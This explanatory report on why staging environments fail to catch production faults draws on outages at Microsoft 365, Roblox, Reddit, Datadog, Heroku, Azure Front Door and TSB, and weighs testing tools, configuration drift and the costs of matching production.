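User reports followed the same pattern. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counted more than 7.7 million complaints in 60 hours on Downdetector, a site where people report faults. US reports peaked at 1:25 pm Eastern time (18:25 UTC), about two hours after the outage began. Some UK hospitals rescheduled procedures, and Immigration New Zealand paused visa processing.

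### Why restarted servers froze again

At first the engineers saw high load on the gateway, which could have meant a surge of users. By 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, they had worked out that total traffic was not the cause. Too many servers were missing, and the remaining servers were handling their work.

Restarting the missing servers did not help by itself, because the overload had become a metastable failure, meaning that it sustained itself. Each server came back with the defect still in place, received a flood of waiting requests and froze again. For example, if demand requires 70% of the fleet and engineers bring back only 10%, with no other servers running, each server faces seven times the work it can do.

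Lamanna wrote that rollback, flighting (Microsoft's term for releasing a change to selected groups) and feature flags could not quickly reverse code that was more than three months old. Microsoft's automated recovery systems had not been designed for a failure on this scale either. Engineers therefore built an update that restored the earlier connection-handling code, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

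Installing the update took five steps on each server, according to El Cronista. Engineers took the server out of service, restarted it from its frozen state, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. They worked on large blocks of servers at a time, in some cases more than half a region, and brought traffic back gradually. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they had removed the faulty code from part of the capacity. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November.

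Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office applications recovered earlier because they could switch away from the gateway, which Exchange Online could not do. To avoid losing messages, Microsoft doubled how long Exchange Online kept trying to deliver mail, from 24 hours to 48, and it found no permanently lost business messages. It also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes of the outage.

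Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists the main repairs: changes to how the system redistributes traffic, smaller failure zones, a partitioned gateway and a different response when Teams traffic has to move. Some of the work runs into 2027, and parts have no date yet. Windows Central expects no similar outages once Microsoft completes the list. That seems optimistic, because the repairs should make the next cascade smaller but wouldn't detect a new lock defect that appears only on the newest servers.

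### Roblox, October 2021

Roblox, an online game platform, had already discovered that more powerful servers can make contention worse. Its programs found one another through Consul, a HashiCorp system that served much the same purpose as DNS did at OpenAI. On 28 October 2021, Consul slowed so badly that the whole platform went down for 73 hours. Roblox explains why in *Roblox Return to Service* (2022).

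Over several months, Roblox had switched some of its services to streaming, a new way of receiving updates from Consul that was meant to use less processor time and network capacity. The results were good. On 27 October it enabled streaming for the service that routes traffic and also increased the number of routing machines by 50%. The system ran well for almost a day.

Streaming was more efficient than the old method under most conditions, but it passed updates through fewer internal channels. When Consul had to handle very heavy reading and writing at the same time, work backed up at a single channel, which delayed writes and slowed Consul for everybody.

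Early in the outage, the symptoms reasonably led the engineers to suspect failing or inadequate hardware. They moved Consul from servers with 64 cores to new ones with 128, but performance did not improve. The new servers had two processors, each with its own nearby memory, and sharing data between the two takes longer than sharing it within one, which made the contention worse. The engineers disabled streaming on 30 October, and Consul's write speed returned to normal.

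A second fault slowed the investigation. Some of Consul's servers were still slow because of BoltDB, the software that stored their records on disk. BoltDB kept a list of the free space left by deleted records, and rewrote the whole list each time it added data. The list had grown so long that adding 16 kilobytes or less could mean writing 7.8 megabytes. A newly installed test system would have had almost no free space to list, so this fault depended on the system's age rather than its number of machines.

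Roblox could not reopen as soon as Consul was healthy, because its caches were empty and the databases behind them could not have served every player directly. Engineers rebuilt the caches and then admitted players in steps of roughly 10%, checking the load after each step. Roblox also found that some of the monitoring that would have helped diagnose the problem had relied on Consul.

The four outages differ most in how long the change ran before anything went wrong.

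| Outage | Change | Condition a small test lacked | Time before failure | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | New telemetry service | Clusters above a certain size | About 20 minutes | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| Kinesis, 2020 | More front servers | The full number of servers | About 90 minutes | About 17 hours |
| Roblox, 2021 | Streaming enabled, more routing machines | Very heavy reading and writing together | Almost a day | 73 hours |
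| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Fix to gateway code | Many-core servers with the changed traffic | Over three months | 23 hours 50 minutes |

A fault that depends only on size tends to appear soon after a change reaches full size. The DNS cache caused the delay at OpenAI, and much of the delay at Kinesis was the time servers took to open threads to the new machines. A fault that also needs a particular pattern of traffic can stay hidden until that pattern occurs. Microsoft's gateway code had run at full size since the summer, so a production-sized staging environment would have caught the defect only if it had also had the newer servers and the traffic of 12 November.

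### Searching for size-dependent bugs on one computer

Testing at full size is the most direct way to look for these faults, but few teams can afford thousands of spare machines. Researchers at the University of Chicago and their collaborators have tried to find them with far less equipment. *Scalability Bugs* (2017), a short HotOS workshop paper by Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, uses that name for latent bugs that appear in large deployments but not in small or medium ones.

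A typical example comes from Cassandra, a database that spreads its records over many machines. The machines regularly exchange messages to show that they are still running. When a machine joined or left, the others recalculated which of them should hold which records, and in one old version the time this took grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines. At that rate, a calculation that takes 1 millisecond with 20 machines would take 1 second with 200 and 8 seconds with 400. The calculation also blocked the regular messages, and in a large cluster it took so long that healthy machines repeatedly appeared dead to one another and then alive again.

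*ScaleCheck* (2019), by Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, presents a two-part method. First, a program searches the source code, without running it, for data structures that grow with the size of the cluster. It then looks for loops that go through them, especially loops inside other loops, and lists the suspicious functions. The second part tests the real code by running hundreds of copies of the database on a single computer, each acting as a separate machine.

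Running hundreds of copies on one computer can distort their timing. Suppose 500 copies each need 1 second of processor time for the same calculation, and the computer has 16 cores. The copies would take about 31 seconds to finish, while 500 real machines would take 1 second. The delays would make healthy machines appear dead. ScaleCheck avoids this by running a processor-heavy function beforehand and recording its result and how long it took. During the test, each copy sleeps for the recorded time and then uses the recorded result. Sleeping takes almost no processor time, so hundreds of copies can do it at once and the timing stays realistic.

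ScaleCheck exposed both known and previously unknown bugs in Cassandra, the Hadoop file system and two other storage systems, using simulated clusters of up to 512 machines on one 16-core computer. This is strong evidence that the cost of full-size hardware doesn't have to prevent a team from testing at the scale of hundreds of machines.

The method suits some of these outages better than others. A search for work that grows with the cluster could plausibly have flagged the operations that overloaded OpenAI's API servers, but only if someone had thought to examine Kubernetes before a settings change made every machine call those operations. A simulation of 512 machines might have been too small, since OpenAI's large clusters had thousands. A 512-server test of Kinesis would have stayed below the thread limit, but counting a server's threads at two cluster sizes would have shown one more thread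 for each added server.

ScaleCheck would probably have missed the defects at Microsoft and Roblox. It replaces a calculation with a sleep of the same length, which removes the contention between cores that the calculation would cause. Even without that substitution, a 16-core computer cannot reproduce the contention on a 128-core server. To find that kind of fault, a team needs at least one of the largest servers it uses in production, and traffic like that of the worst hour those servers will face.

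## How do staging and production come to differ?

A team knows that staging is smaller than production because the team chose the size, but many other differences appear without anyone deciding on them. An engineer at the online shop might raise a limit on one production server during a busy evening and forget to record the change. Six months later, staging still has the old limit and nobody remembers raising it in production.

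When staging and production come to differ, engineers call it configuration drift. Guinan, Tamboli and Jansen (2024), in *Configuration drift*, use the term more narrowly, for the gap between the configuration stored in a team's code repository and the configuration actually running. By that definition, staging and production can differ even if neither has drifted, because each can match its own stored configuration exactly.

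Drift often starts with an urgent repair. *Drift Detection in Kubernetes*, from the Kubernetes tool vendor Komodor, describes engineers who change a live system by hand during an outage and never copy the change into the stored configuration. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, adds that the people who made these fixes change teams or leave, until nobody dares to touch the system. A later deployment can also erase the fix. In an example from IBM, an engineer lets one busy server open more connections, and the load balancer starts sending it more traffic. A deployment then replaces that server with one that lacks the fix.

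Staging and production also come to differ for reasons largely unrelated to forgotten repairs. Some updates skip staging on the way to production, some faults occur only when two versions of a program run at once, and teams create some differences on purpose.

### Clusters that teams built by hand

On 14 March 2023 the discussion site Reddit went down for 314 minutes after engineers upgraded Kubernetes on its oldest and largest cluster, which ran the core of the site. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*, a lesson based on Reddit's post-incident report, traces the failure to one label, a tag that Kubernetes attaches to machines so that other software can select them.

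Calico, the networking software on Reddit's cluster, used a label to choose its route reflectors. Every machine in a cluster needs a record of which programs run on which other machines. If each pair of machines exchanged this information directly, 1,000 machines would need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 connections. Route reflectors collect the information and pass it on, so each machine needs only a few connections. A small cluster can work without them, so a small staging cluster may not contain the part that failed at Reddit.

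1. Engineers moved the cluster from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24, and the upgrade renamed the label.
2. Calico went on looking for machines with the old name and found none, so the cluster had no route reflectors.
3. Programs across the cluster lost contact with one another.

The lesson describes the upgrade as routine and well practised, so Reddit had good reason to trust the procedure. But earlier upgrades were much weaker evidence that it would work on this cluster, which the lesson calls a "snowflake", engineers' slang for a system with a setup of its own. If only this cluster chose its reflectors by the old label, successful upgrades elsewhere would not have exposed the fault. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages* notes that the cause was very hard to pinpoint, and that Reddit had to choose between repairing the cluster in place and a lengthy restore.

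Clusters can fall out of date when a team is busy with other work. In an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, an engineer recalls that his small team was occupied with other migrations and left one cluster on Kubernetes 1.5 when 1.13 was already out. Setting up infrastructure by hand is also common. Ten of the 17 practitioners whom Nazário and colleagues interviewed described setting up at least some of it manually, although the researchers had looked for people whose companies were adopting automation.

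David Morrison, a researcher who builds simulation tools, used the Reddit outage as his main case in a talk about upgrades. *Stop reading changelogs* (Morrison, 2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers read the release notes for every component, fix what breaks in a test cluster, upgrade production, and discover there what they missed. Morrison considers an exact replica of production impossible and proposes simulating the cluster from production data instead. His tool, SimKube, runs tests with few resources, but it leaves out networking, so it could not have reproduced the Reddit outage. A simpler check might have prevented it. Upgrading any disposable cluster would have shown the label changing, and searching the old cluster's settings for the old name would then have found the dependence.

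### Updates that skipped staging

Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, runs its service on three cloud providers, and its regions have no direct connections with one another. On 8 March 2023, it lost more than 60% of its machines within about an hour, across several regions and providers. In *2023-03-08 incident*, Bernaille (2023) traces the cause to a change that people outside Datadog had made more than two years earlier.

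The machines ran Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Ubuntu includes systemd, a set of programs that manage basic services. One of these programs, systemd-networkd, manages network settings. The machines also ran Cilium, which writes the routing rules that tell a machine where to send network traffic.

1. In December 2020 the developers of systemd changed systemd-networkd so that it deletes any routing rules it does not recognise when it starts.
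2. Datadog began testing Ubuntu 22.04, the first version it used that contained this change, in June 2022. From November it installed that version gradually in production, and by March more than 90% of its machines had it.
3. Nothing went wrong during those months because systemd-networkd started only on new machines, before Cilium had written any rules.
4. On 7 March 2023 Ubuntu published a security patch for systemd. Installing it restarts systemd-networkd.
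5. Datadog had left Ubuntu's automatic updates switched on, and they ran on every machine between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. Machines that had already downloaded the patch installed it.
6. On those machines, systemd-networkd restarted and deleted Cilium's rules.

One standard rule keeps traffic addressed to a machine on that machine. Cilium had moved this rule lower in the list, and the restart deleted the moved rule without putting the original back. When a reply arrived, the machine sent it out again, and the cloud provider's network discarded it.

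Datadog rolls out operating-system updates in eight steps. An update goes to experimental clusters, then to one staging cluster, then to a few more, and then to all of them, before it reaches production in the smallest region. Engineers wait between a week and a month after each step. Ubuntu's automatic updates bypassed this process, and staging machines with the same settings would have updated in the same hour as production, too late for engineers to catch a problem first. Datadog didn't need the automatic updates, since it applied security patches by regularly replacing its machines. It had used Ubuntu for years without trouble and had never turned the automatic updates off.

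The providers then responded differently to the same fault. Google Cloud and Azure left the disconnected machines running, so Datadog could restart them with their data intact. AWS detected that its machines were unhealthy and had replaced about 60% of them in one region by 08:00 UTC. Many services there recovered quickly, and Datadog at first thought its AWS regions were in better shape. But replacing the machines had erased the data on their local disks, which made those regions much harder to restore.

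Two years after Datadog published this account, nearly the same failure hit two other companies on the same morning. Heroku, which hosts other businesses' applications, lost service at 06:00 UTC on 10 June 2025, and many customers were down for up to 24 hours. Heroku (2025) reports that an automatic operating-system update, which should have been disabled, restarted the network service on production machines. An old script applied the correct routes only when a machine first started, so the restart left customers' programs unable to make outgoing connections. Engineers noticed the missing routes at 11:54 and identified the update at 13:42. Heroku's internal tools and public status page ran on the same infrastructure, which slowed the repair and the announcements. Heroku took eight hours to publicly acknowledge the outage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a newsletter about software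 companies.

At 06:36 UTC that morning, OpenAI began losing its connection to machines with GPUs, the processors that run its models. A daily system update had restarted systemd-networkd, which conflicted with another networking program and removed every network route. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the machines, so engineers had to reinstall the software on them.

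Staging machines at all three companies could have had the same software as production and still missed the fault. Bernaille explains that every new machine started its network service in the right order, and the fault appeared only if the service restarted on a machine already in use. Restarting each system service on a busy test machine takes minutes and would very probably have exposed the problem at Datadog and Heroku.

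Heroku and OpenAI turned off the automatic updates. This prevents a repeat, but the machines still need security patches, and resuming paused updates can also cause an outage. In September 2026, a temporary restriction on operating-system updates expired at Azure. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), many network gateways then resumed updating at about the same time and restarted. Each one requested its configuration from a regional control plane, and an earlier change had made those requests slower to process. The combined requests overwhelmed the control planes, and customers in more than thirty regions had intermittent failures over nearly six hours. Microsoft normally rolls out such updates gradually and now plans to do the same when paused updates resume.

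### Two versions at the same time

Tests usually run one version of a program, but during a gradual rollout, production runs the old and new versions together, sometimes for weeks. Azure Front Door, a worldwide network of servers that relays traffic to customers' websites, failed while running both versions on 29 October 2025. The outage lasted nearly nine hours and also disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and the website where customers manage Azure, according to InfoQ (2025).

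Front Door's control plane translates a customer's settings into metadata that the servers can use. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* how the metadata caused the failure.

1. Two versions of the control plane processed a sequence of customer changes, and the combination produced metadata that was incompatible with the software on the servers.
2. A protection system sent the metadata to a canary group and then to larger groups. On each server a master process loaded it, passed it to the worker processes that handle customers' traffic, and reported success.
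3. Every health check passed, so the system saved the new configuration as its "last known good" copy, the one it would use for a rollback.
4. The master process later cleaned up memory that the old configuration had used. A latent defect in the code that counted which memory was still in use made the process crash.
5. The crash stopped all traffic handling on that server. To recover, the master process had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

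The rollout was gradual but historically took only 5 to 10 minutes worldwide. The health checks ran before the dangerous step, so the canary group couldn't reveal a crash that happened after it reported success.

Accounts of the trigger differ. InfoQ quotes Microsoft's review as attributing the disruption to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change", which suggests a mistake. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, a notice from an affected customer, includes a Microsoft summary that describes the changes as valid. Tiwari and colleagues' explanation fits the notice better, because they locate the defects in Microsoft's control plane and servers. If they are right, stricter checks on what customers entered would not have helped.

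Testing one version of the control plane at a time misses sequences that can occur during a rollout, when either the old or the new version may process each customer change. Two changes can be processed in four sequences: old–old, new–new, old–new and new–old. Single-version tests cover only the first two. Five changes have 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, and the tests still cover only two. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out a new version of the control plane, which leaves plenty of time for a mixed sequence to occur.

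Earlier that month, on 7 October, a different defect created faulty metadata, and the same protection system stopped it from spreading. Two days later engineers cleaned up the blocked metadata by hand, which bypassed the checks and let it through. Availability fell by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

Microsoft's repairs address both incidents. Maintenance work must now pass the same checks as customers' changes, and servers finish processing a configuration before they report success. Microsoft also lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes. It set February 2026 as the target for completing tests across several control-plane versions and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unexpected inputs. It also planned to add Food Taster, a separate process on every server that takes no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first. If Food Taster fails, the processes that serve customers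 keep the old configuration. This tests the configuration on the exact machine and software that will use it, so version differences between staging and production no longer matter for that step. However, it can only catch faults that occur during loading.

Mixed versions also cause failures outside Microsoft. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), a paper from a leading operating systems conference, examined 123 user-reported upgrade failures in eight widely used distributed systems. The researchers then built DUPTester, which tests upgrades and found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, and DUPChecker, which examines code without running it and found more than 800 incompatibilities between the data formats of different versions.

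An incompatibility of this type would arise if version 1 of the shop's software stored a delivery charge as 450, meaning pence, and version 2 expected pounds. Each version would work with its own records, but after the upgrade a customer might owe £450 for delivery. The 800 incompatibilities are places where an upgrade could fail, and many may never cause an outage. Still, the developers of HBase, a widely used database, asked to add DUPChecker to their own tools, which suggests they found the warnings useful. The tools also take fewer resources than a full copy of production, because format checks need only the source code of the two versions.

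### Differences that teams create on purpose

A staging environment with production's passwords could charge customers' cards or delete their orders, so teams give it separate passwords, keys and permissions, along with test connections to outside companies. Nine of the 17 practitioners in Nazário and colleagues' study described restrictions on access between environments. One explained that some clients host the software themselves, so his team may not be able to reach production at all.

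An outage at CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, shows the danger of weak separation between staging and production. On 11 March 2021, an update to a staging cluster also removed networking software from the main production cluster (CircleCI, 2021). The company's website was unavailable to customers for 1 hour and 54 minutes. Engineers first suspected DNS and AWS because nobody immediately realised that a deployment to staging could have affected production.

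Using separate accounts for staging and production can hide permission errors from tests. Suppose the shop's developer adds a feature that saves receipts in a new storage folder. The staging account can write to every folder, so the test passes. The production account can write only to folders that an administrator has listed, so the same code fails on the first real receipt. More test data would not reveal the missing permission. The developer could find it by checking production's permissions, or by saving a dummy receipt with the production account before any customer uses the feature.

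Because these differences are necessary, teams need a reliable way to keep each environment's settings separate. Nazário and colleagues sorted the participants' methods into eight strategies, and some participants used more than one.

| Strategy | Participants | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual configuration | 6 | People change settings in each environment | Slow and prone to mistakes |
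| Automated deployment pipeline | 4 | The pipeline builds and installs for a chosen environment | Complex to maintain |
| Hosting platform | 4 | The platform stores each environment's settings | Dependence on the provider |
| Web server configuration | 4 | Each server supplies settings such as database addresses | Sensitive settings on a remote server |
| Build profiles | 2 | The build adds one environment's settings to the package | A full rebuild for every change |
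| Configuration management plan | 2 | One script sets up all environments with different values | Needs specialist skills |
| Database tables | 2 | Programs read their settings from a database | Extra load and complexity |
| Operating system configuration | 2 | Programs read settings from the machine | Privileged users can read them as plain text |

Build profiles have another drawback for testing. If the build puts the settings inside the package, staging and production receive different packages, and customers never get the one that passed in staging. Most of the other strategies can avoid this by installing the same package everywhere and supplying the settings separately. A participant who used Terraform, a tool that creates servers and networks from written descriptions, said her team used the same description for every environment and changed only the values.

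The participants' satisfaction ratings may not mean that their methods kept staging and production the same. One participant said his methods met his needs "100%", but also said that his team had to run database setup routines by hand in each new environment. Forgetting one could make production differ from staging. The study was published in 2025, but its interviews took place between August 2021 and January 2023.

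### How tools detect drift

Terraform is an example of infrastructure as code, the practice of describing servers, networks and settings in files that a program can apply. The files give the declared state, meaning what the team intends to have. A tool can then look for drift by reading the files, fetching the live system's current settings, and listing the differences. Argo CD, which Guinan and colleagues recommend, makes this comparison for Kubernetes clusters.

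For example, the shop's files might limit each server to 20 database connections, while someone has set one server's limit to 50. The tool reports the difference, and some tools can also reset the limit to 20 automatically. That is risky if someone raised it as an emergency fix and the server still needs the higher limit.

Teams have to compare the cluster with its configuration files regularly to detect drift. The team in the USENIX article had an internal tool that applied configuration files only after somebody changed one in the repository, which made drift harder to detect. If an engineer altered the cluster directly, no file changed, so the tool wasn't triggered.

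Even regular comparison covers only what the team has declared and the tool can read. Datadog's failure involved a systemd package and routing rules that Cilium wrote while the machines were running. A tool that compared Kubernetes settings with the files that declare them would probably have found no difference as the machines lost their connections. Heroku (2025) said in a follow-up that it was still "investigating the feasibility of monitoring operating system drift" after stopping the updates and auditing its machine images.

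A declaration can also be out of date. If Reddit had stored its Calico settings in files, the files could have matched the live settings, because both would have used the old label. The method also would not have caught the faulty metadata at Front Door, because Microsoft's software generated it from customers' settings and no engineer had written a correct version to compare it with.

Most drift tools compare each environment with its own files, so they won't report that production allows 50 connections and staging 20 if each environment's files specify those limits. A team can compare the two sets of files directly, but then it must separate the intended differences from the mistakes. That is manageable if both environments share one description and differ only in a short list of values, but much harder if people built them separately. Removing the differences altogether also has drawbacks.

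Heroku's main remedy is immutable infrastructure, in which nobody changes a running machine. To make an update, engineers build and test a new machine image, then replace the old machine. This removes changes that have accumulated by hand and lets staging and production start from the same image. But it works only if nothing else can alter a machine between replacements. Although Datadog already replaced its machines regularly, Ubuntu's automatic updater changed them overnight.

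## What would it cost to make staging match production?

Tools can keep two sets of settings alike fairly cheaply, but settings are only one of the differences between staging and production. *Dev/prod parity*, one of the Twelve-Factor App's twelve rules for building online software, calls for keeping development (where programmers write and try out code), staging and production as similar as possible, not only in their settings.

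The rule covers time, people and tools. Code should reach production within hours of a developer writing it, not weeks, and the people who write it should also deploy it. Every environment should use the same type and version of each database, cache and message queue. A developer might prefer SQLite, a lightweight database, on her own machine while production uses PostgreSQL. Even if an adapter is meant to hide the differences, small incompatibilities can let code pass in staging and fail in production. The distributed-cache fault that Sillito and Kutomi described was this kind of failure.

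Textbooks repeat the advice to make staging match production. O'Reilly's *Factor 10*, an extract from a book on software operations, argues that a deployment to production is too late to find a production-specific bug, and that even a laptop can now run a production-like environment. O'Reilly's *Environment Parity* describes many companies whose environments differ in database drivers, firewall rules and capacity, and whose staff fear every deployment.

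The Twelve-Factor App calls the cost of parity low. That is believable for types and versions of software, because one small server can run the right version of PostgreSQL. Matching production's size is much more expensive.

### What the servers would cost

Suppose the online shop has grown to 2,000 production servers and rents each one for $0.50 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so production costs 2,000 × $0.50 × 8,760 = $8.76 million a year.

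| Environment | Servers | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 2,000 | 8,760 | $8,760,000 |
| Permanent full copy | 2,000 | 8,760 | $8,760,000 |
| Full-size copy, 40 hours a month | 2,000 | 480 | $480,000 |
| Permanent 5% copy | 100 | 8,760 | $438,000 |
| 5% copy, 12 hours a day | 100 | 4,380 | $219,000 |

The full-size copy that runs for 40 hours a month costs about as much as the permanent 5% copy, but they find different faults. The monitoring program's load on the control plane grew with the square of the number of machines. On the small copy's 100 machines, it would use 2.5% of the control plane's capacity, too little for anyone to notice, but it would overwhelm the full-size copy soon after starting. A program that slowly fills its disks with log messages is more likely to fail on the small copy, which runs all month. The shop could have both copies for $918,000,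 about a tenth of its production bill.

These figures cover only servers. Storage, network traffic, software licences and engineers to maintain the copy would cost extra. The part-time prices apply only if the shop rents servers by the hour. A company with its own data centres would have to buy the second set of machines even if it used them for only 40 hours a month.

Nazário and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, and seven mentioned controlling costs. One said his team rents less powerful machines for development than for production and turns the development machines off at night. Turning them off has little effect on what daytime tests can find, but using weaker machines can hide a fault completely, as it did in Microsoft's test labs before the Microsoft 365 outage.

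### What a full copy would still lack

For $8.76 million a year the shop would get 2,000 idle servers. It would still be missing:

- **Real traffic.** The team would have to generate requests, and it can only generate the mixtures it thinks of. Microsoft's gateway defect needed an unusual mixture.
- **Real data.** Customers' records contain personal information, so the team has to invent records or alter real ones.
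- **Outside partners.** A payment company is unlikely to build a second full-size system for one shop's tests. It typically offers a test connection, which may have different limits and give different answers.
- **Accumulated state.** A new copy has no years of deleted records, forgotten repairs or half-finished upgrades, so it would not have had the long free-space list that slowed Roblox's storage software.

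### TSB's decision to test one data centre

In 2018 the British bank TSB had the equipment for a more realistic test but chose not to use all of it. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which had bought TSB in 2015, wanted to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's own platform. Its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform in two data centres. Both would serve customers at the same time, an arrangement called active-active, so that one could carry on if the other failed.

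According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, TSB originally planned to run its non-functional tests on both data centres together. These tests check how a system performs with large numbers of users. In the weeks before the move, TSB accepted a counter-proposal from SABIS to test only one data centre.

A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB and SABIS had no separate environment for performance tests and ran them in the new production environment, according to Tech Monitor. By then TSB had moved some services there, including cash machines, and kept one data centre for live use. SABIS recommended testing only the other data centre to avoid interrupting the cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. Data Center Dynamics reported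 that it was unclear whether the interruption would have been significant.

According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how banks treat customers, TSB decided around the end of February 2018 not to run a full test. It considered the risk that the test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of leaving it out. It saw the decision as purely technical, and nobody documented it or referred it upwards.

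TSB weakened another safeguard that February. It had already agreed to accept the platform's configuration records from SABIS instead of design documents, and it now decided not to require the complete set of records. The Financial Conduct Authority notes that the lack of documents made testing more important. The specification called for identical data centres, but TSB (2019) acknowledged that their configurations differed in certain areas, so comparing complete records from the two might also have exposed the fault without a load test.

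TSB switched to the new platform on Sunday 22 April 2018. The data moved across correctly, but many customers couldn't access it. They made about 900,000 login attempts on the Monday, and only about 10% of those to internet banking succeeded. The mobile app's success rate rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. Customers who telephoned waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of those in the queue gave up. TSB could not go back to Lloyds's systems, so it had to repair the new platform while customers were using it. Service did not fully return to normal until 10 December.

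No published count covers everyone affected. The Bank of England says the initial problems affected every branch and "a significant proportion" of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling. Finextra puts the failure's cost to the bank at £366 million.

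Slaughter and May concluded that testing only one of TSB's two data centres made the configuration faults impossible to identify. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks testing both would likely have found the fault that made internet and mobile banking unavailable for periods after the move. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the faults. The PRA's more cautious view fits the whole incident better, since there were also problems with coding and capacity. A load test would probably not have revealed that 440 customers could see the accounts of people closely linked to them.

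The tests on the single data centre were also weaker than planned. Tech Monitor reports that the bank lowered its load target for internet banking after the service missed the original one. IBM, which TSB called in to help during the crisis, reported on 29 April that performance testing "did not provide the required evidence of capacity", according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*.

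TSB's board had seen other evidence that looked reassuring, including nine successful rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot covered only about 0.03% as many people as TSB's 5.2 million customers, so it could show that the features worked but very little about load. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, told BBC News (*TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*) that the decision to test one data centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". The final test report did mention the gap for internet and mobile banking, but it arrived the afternoon before the board met, and the memo about the tests didn't explicitly mention it.

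### Cheaper ways to get part of the match

Instead of keeping a large copy, a team can build a small environment for each change and delete it after the tests. Ten servers for eight hours would cost the shop $40, so 500 changes a month would cost $240,000 a year. Each environment starts from the team's current configuration files and is deleted before it can drift. However, it is also deleted before old data or slow leaks can build up, so tests can miss the failures they cause. Tests on ten servers also show little about how the system behaves at full size.

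The environment also needs every program that the changed one communicates with. This is easy for a small application. One practitioner told Nazário and colleagues that a single tool sets up everything a new developer needs to run his team's software. Coursera has hundreds of components, and starting all of them for every change would cost far more than $40. Its engineers use the production components instead, as Carroll and colleagues explain.

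1. An engineer installs the new version of one component in production, where no customer's request can reach it.
2. A test sends a request with a signed label that names the new version.
3. Routing software sends the labelled request to the new version of that component and to the normal production version of all the others.
4. When a component needs data, it sees the label and uses a separate staging database.

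Before it releases a change, Coursera uses this method to check more than 400 tasks that users perform. The new component runs against the real versions of the components around it, with their real settings. Many teams can test at once, whereas a full clone can serve only one team at a time unless the teams coordinate.

The method doesn't test how the new version handles load, because that version receives only test requests until its release. It also doesn't work for some changes, such as upgrades to the routing software, which affect all the components at once. Coursera needs other methods for those, such as test infrastructure built for the purpose. Test requests can also strain production in unusual ways. Coursera launches at most two new degrees in a typical month, but its tests create hundreds a day in the staging databases.

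Coursera's engineers accept that their testing method poses some risk to production. Their target of 99.95% availability allows just over 20 minutes of failure a month, and they are willing to let testing cause some of it. They believe the method prevents much more downtime than it causes, but they base this on their own experience and give no count of outages before and after adopting it.

A company that wants to keep test requests out of production can use the same routing in one shared staging system that runs a stable version of every component. The company then has to keep those versions up to date, and a broken one can make everyone's tests fail.

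Cloning production's databases gives staging some of the accumulated state that new environments lack. Coursera copies its databases to staging daily, leaving out sensitive data. Copy-on-write makes cloning fairly cheap, because the clone shares its stored data with the original and saves only later changes. If tests alter 1% of a 10-terabyte database, the clone needs about 100 extra gigabytes. Coursera also keeps courses labelled as fake in its production database, so they go through every change to the database's structure and are included in each copy sent to staging.

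The way a team makes the clone affects which problems the clone can show. An exact copy of the stored files would have included Roblox's long list of free space, but exporting the records and loading them into a new database would have left it out. Neither method copies the caches, the connections or the condition of servers that have been running for months.

### Whether to keep a staging copy

Carroll and colleagues argue that companies keep separate test environments out of habit, without weighing the costs against the benefits. A single staging system costs money, and teams have to wait their turn to use it. Teams also tend to postpone its security updates, which leaves it open to attack. Carroll and colleagues say their approach abolishes bugs that developers cannot reproduce, and they cite an estimate that these make up about 4% of all bugs. That claim is too strong because the method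 leaves out load, and 4% is a small share, so the savings in money and waiting time are a better argument for the approach.

A separate copy is most worth keeping when a company cannot make a change gradually or undo it. TSB, for example, moved most of its banking operations in one weekend with no way back, whereas Coursera can send a bad component's traffic back to the old version within minutes. A separate copy also lets engineers overload a database or cut a network connection on purpose without using up the minutes of failure that customers will tolerate.

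A company can run a full-size copy only when it needs one. Suppose a fault that only a full-size test would catch costs the shop $2 million. A permanent copy would have to prevent more than four such faults a year to pay for its servers, while the 40-hour copy would have to prevent about one every four years. The shop could save those hours for its riskiest changes. TSB already had a second data centre, so it wouldn't have needed to rent servers, but the fuller test might have interrupted its cash machines.

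## Why does test data miss the records that break production?

Even if the online shop rented 2,000 spare servers for a weekend, it would still have to decide which records to put on them. A complete copy of production's data would be the most realistic choice. Li, Grechanik and Poshyvanyk (2014) write in *Sanitizing And Minimizing Databases For Software Application Test Outsourcing* that companies avoid full copies because privacy laws restrict who may see the records and because a large database takes a long time to anonymise, distribute and test with. Every extra copy also gives a thief another place to steal the records from.

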